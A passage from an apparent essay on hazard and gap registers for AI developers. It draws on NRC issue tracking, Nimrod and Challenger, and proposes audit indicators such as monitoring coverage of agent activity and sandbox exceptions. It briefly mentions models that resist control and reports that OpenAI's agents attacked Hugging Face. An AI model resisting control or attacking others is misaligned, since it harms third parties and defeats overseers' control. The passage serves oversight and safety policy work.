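A closed entry is harder to interpret. Even if every decision to close an issue was right, the word "resolved" doesn't show whether any plant changed. The NRC called an issue resolved if it led to a new requirement or guidance, or if someone with authority documented a decision that no change was necessary. The NRC's status table lists all 27 "unresolved safety issues" as completed. Of 258 newer safety issues, the NRC resolved 24 with a new requirement or guidance and 66 without one, and dropped 108. Most of the rest overlapped with other issues.

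The list's entry criteria also exclude some problems. An issue must now be "well defined, discrete, and technical", and staff must be able to determine its risk without long research. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined six proposals from 2014 to 2018 and found that the agency had closed five for failing at least one of seven criteria. The criteria keep the programme manageable and send some issues to other offices. But a hazard that arises from a combination of staffing, delay and several pieces of equipment is neither discrete nor purely technical, so a developer that copied these criteria would reject many system-level gaps.

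### Long lists and clean audits

A register can also fail because it is too long. Haddon-Cave's list of a dozen faults in military safety cases includes excessive length, which consultants used to justify their invoices, and giving minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. An approver with an hour to read a register of 150 entries would have 24 seconds for each. Reading only the six most severe would allow ten minutes for each, enough time to ask questions.

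Engineers need the full register, so the approver should get a separate page listing the most severe entries, the accepted ones and the oldest. Whoever writes that page could leave out something awkward, so the page should also state how many entries the register contains and how many remain open or unassessed. At the Nimrod handover, a line with those numbers would have made it much harder for BAE to suggest that it had finished.

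Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whom Haddon-Cave quotes, describes a related problem. A team may use a diagram to claim that it has acceptably mitigated every hazard, citing the hazard log as proof, even though the log leaves this less clear. People are less likely to check the log the more polished the diagram is.

Auditors ought to catch this, but they often check only whether a register exists and follows the rules. The NRC's inspector general found that three of the six initial screenings, which took between 11 and 198 days, had missed a two-month target. The public website also lacked at least one required document for three proposals. These findings are useful for judging speed and openness, but the auditors did not set out to measure whether the programme made reactors safer.

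Haddon-Cave found the same limitation in evidence to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. An audit of a US federal plan of action and milestones can have the same flaw, because the auditor can confirm that every weakness has an owner, a deadline and a status without testing any repairs. The auditor would learn more by picking ten closed entries at random and trying to reproduce the original problems than by checking the dates on every entry.

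### Reasons to keep quiet

Companies have reasons to write less, and some of them are good ones.

Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer quoted by Inc. Russia, argues that developers avoid describing their plans for a model that resists control partly because they could face a false-advertising claim if they broke a very specific public commitment. This is a real risk for promises, but a gap register consists largely of admissions. Admitting that nothing checks the total of small refunds, for example, makes a company less likely to mislead its customers.

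An admission in the register creates a different problem, because it can help prove that the company knew about a danger. But leaving the register blank doesn't remove that knowledge, and evidence of it can still come out, as Boisjoly's memo and Ray's warnings did after Challenger. A company can use a dated entry, an interim measure and a decision in its defence, which it couldn't do with only an engineer's ignored email. An entry that shows years of inaction would hurt the company's case, arguably with good reason.

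Competition also discourages candour. If one developer publishes 40 gaps and another publishes none, a hurried customer may choose the second. The honest developer can explain that it searched harder, but the customer cannot verify this. Requiring every developer to answer the same questions would remove much of the disadvantage, provided that the registers also show which questions were left blank.

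Penalties for false statements work only if developers must also disclose their known gaps. California's ban on misleading statements has little effect on a developer that keeps quiet about its gaps. If the law also required a list of known gaps, leaving one out would make the list false and expose the developer to the penalty. The penalty should still exempt honest mistakes, or developers will fill the list with warnings too vague to be proved false.

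Employees also need protection when they report a gap that their managers would rather not see. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, recommends a "just culture", which holds people accountable without punishing them for every honest error. He argues that open reports of near misses let an organisation spot a pattern before an accident. That seems right, but protecting employees who report problems does not oblige anyone to act on their reports. The shuttle flew even though Boisjoly had sent his memo to a vice president and copied in four colleagues.

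The strongest reason for secrecy is that a register can help attackers. If the retailer published its first entry in full, fraudsters would learn that they could take just under $15,000 a day without triggering a pause. This is why Carlucci and colleagues, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, would publish only redacted or aggregate indicators. An auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contractor, would see the full data in confidence.

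They suggest several indicators, which a developer might divide like this.

| Indicator | What the public sees | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | the share of agent activity that monitors examine | which activity they do not examine |
| Time from an alert to an intervention | the typical time and the slowest tenth | the record of each alert |
| Agent-written code compared with reviewers' capacity | the trend over each quarter | each team's workload, and a sample of its reviews |
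| Exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules | how many there are and how old they are | each exception and who approved it |

A company's published framework cannot contain most of this, because the figures change from month to month. Carlucci and colleagues note that current AI regulation does not generally require such data. They also acknowledge that transferring it to outside auditors would need careful design to avoid exposing sensitive details.

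The proposal depends heavily on the auditor. QinetiQ was independent of BAE and had access to the reports, but it didn't read them. An AI auditor should therefore publish what it examined and what the developer withheld, even if its detailed findings stay confidential. The developer also shouldn't be able to replace an auditor for asking awkward questions.

### Measuring whether a register is honest

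The most direct test of a register would be to count accidents with and without one, but serious accidents are too rare for this to be practical. Suppose a typical AI team has one every 20 years, a rate of 0.05 a year, and a register would halve that rate to 0.025. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a trial would need about

7.84 × (0.05 + 0.025) / (0.05 − 0.025)² ≈ 940

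team-years in each group, where 7.84 is the constant for those two percentages. With 100 teams in each group, the trial would take more than nine years. Until somebody runs one, outsiders have to judge a register by signs that appear sooner.

One sign is the share of incidents whose hazard was already in the register. Suppose the retailer has 40 incidents in a year and checks each against a copy of the register dated before the incident.

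| Status of the hazard before the incident | Incidents | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed | 10 | how the team searches for hazards |
| Listed and open | 12 | whether repairs and interim measures are too slow |
| Listed and accepted | 13 | whether acceptance has become routine |
| Listed and closed | 5 | whether somebody closed the entry only on paper |

The register had listed the hazard in 30 of the 40 cases, or 75%. A higher figure suggests a more complete list, but not necessarily a safer company, since a company that scored 100% could have foreseen every accident without preventing any. Challenger would count as "listed and accepted", and so would the Nimrod after the ministry rated H73 "Tolerable". The breakdown is therefore more informative than the total, and the retailer should break down its most serious incidents separately.

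Vague entries can inflate this measure, since an entry like "fraud" would match almost anything. Someone other than the register's owner should do the matching, and an entry should count only if it described how the harm could happen. Outsiders can't make this comparison for AI developers, because no major developer appears to publish a dated hazard list with enough detail. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, people had to search a talk and news reports to find out whether anyone had described the danger beforehand.

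The age of open entries is easier to calculate and just as easy to manipulate. If five entries have been open for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 months, their average age is 10 months. The owner can reduce the average to 2.5 months by closing the oldest entry without repairing anything. A company should therefore publish the age of its oldest severe entry, counted from the original date, and the share of closures that a test supports. It should also count how many closed entries it later had to reopen and, for accepted risks, how many times someone has renewed the acceptance without new evidence.

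Some problems in AI have no known solution, so a developer that keeps an entry open for three years may be more honest than one that closes it after three months. The entry's interim measure should show whether the developer is limiting the harm.

The most revealing measure is how many deployment decisions the register's entries changed. A change might be a delay, a narrower release, an extra control or a decision not to deploy. The retailer, for example, might approve 12 updates to its assistant in a year and change its plans for three of them because of the register. If no decisions changed, the team might be fixing every problem before the approval meeting, or the approver might not be reading the entries. The minutes of a few meetings would usually show which explanation is right.

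Public evidence of this kind is almost entirely missing for AI. OpenAI's pauses in training show that the company can stop, but incidents prompted them, and a register is supposed to prompt the same decision earlier. The robotics company that postponed its coding agent because of a table of defeaters did act earlier, but that example is hypothetical.

A company could begin collecting this evidence at its next release. Before reading the register, the approver would write down what she intends to approve and on what conditions. After the meeting, she would write down what she approved and which register entry, if any, changed her mind.
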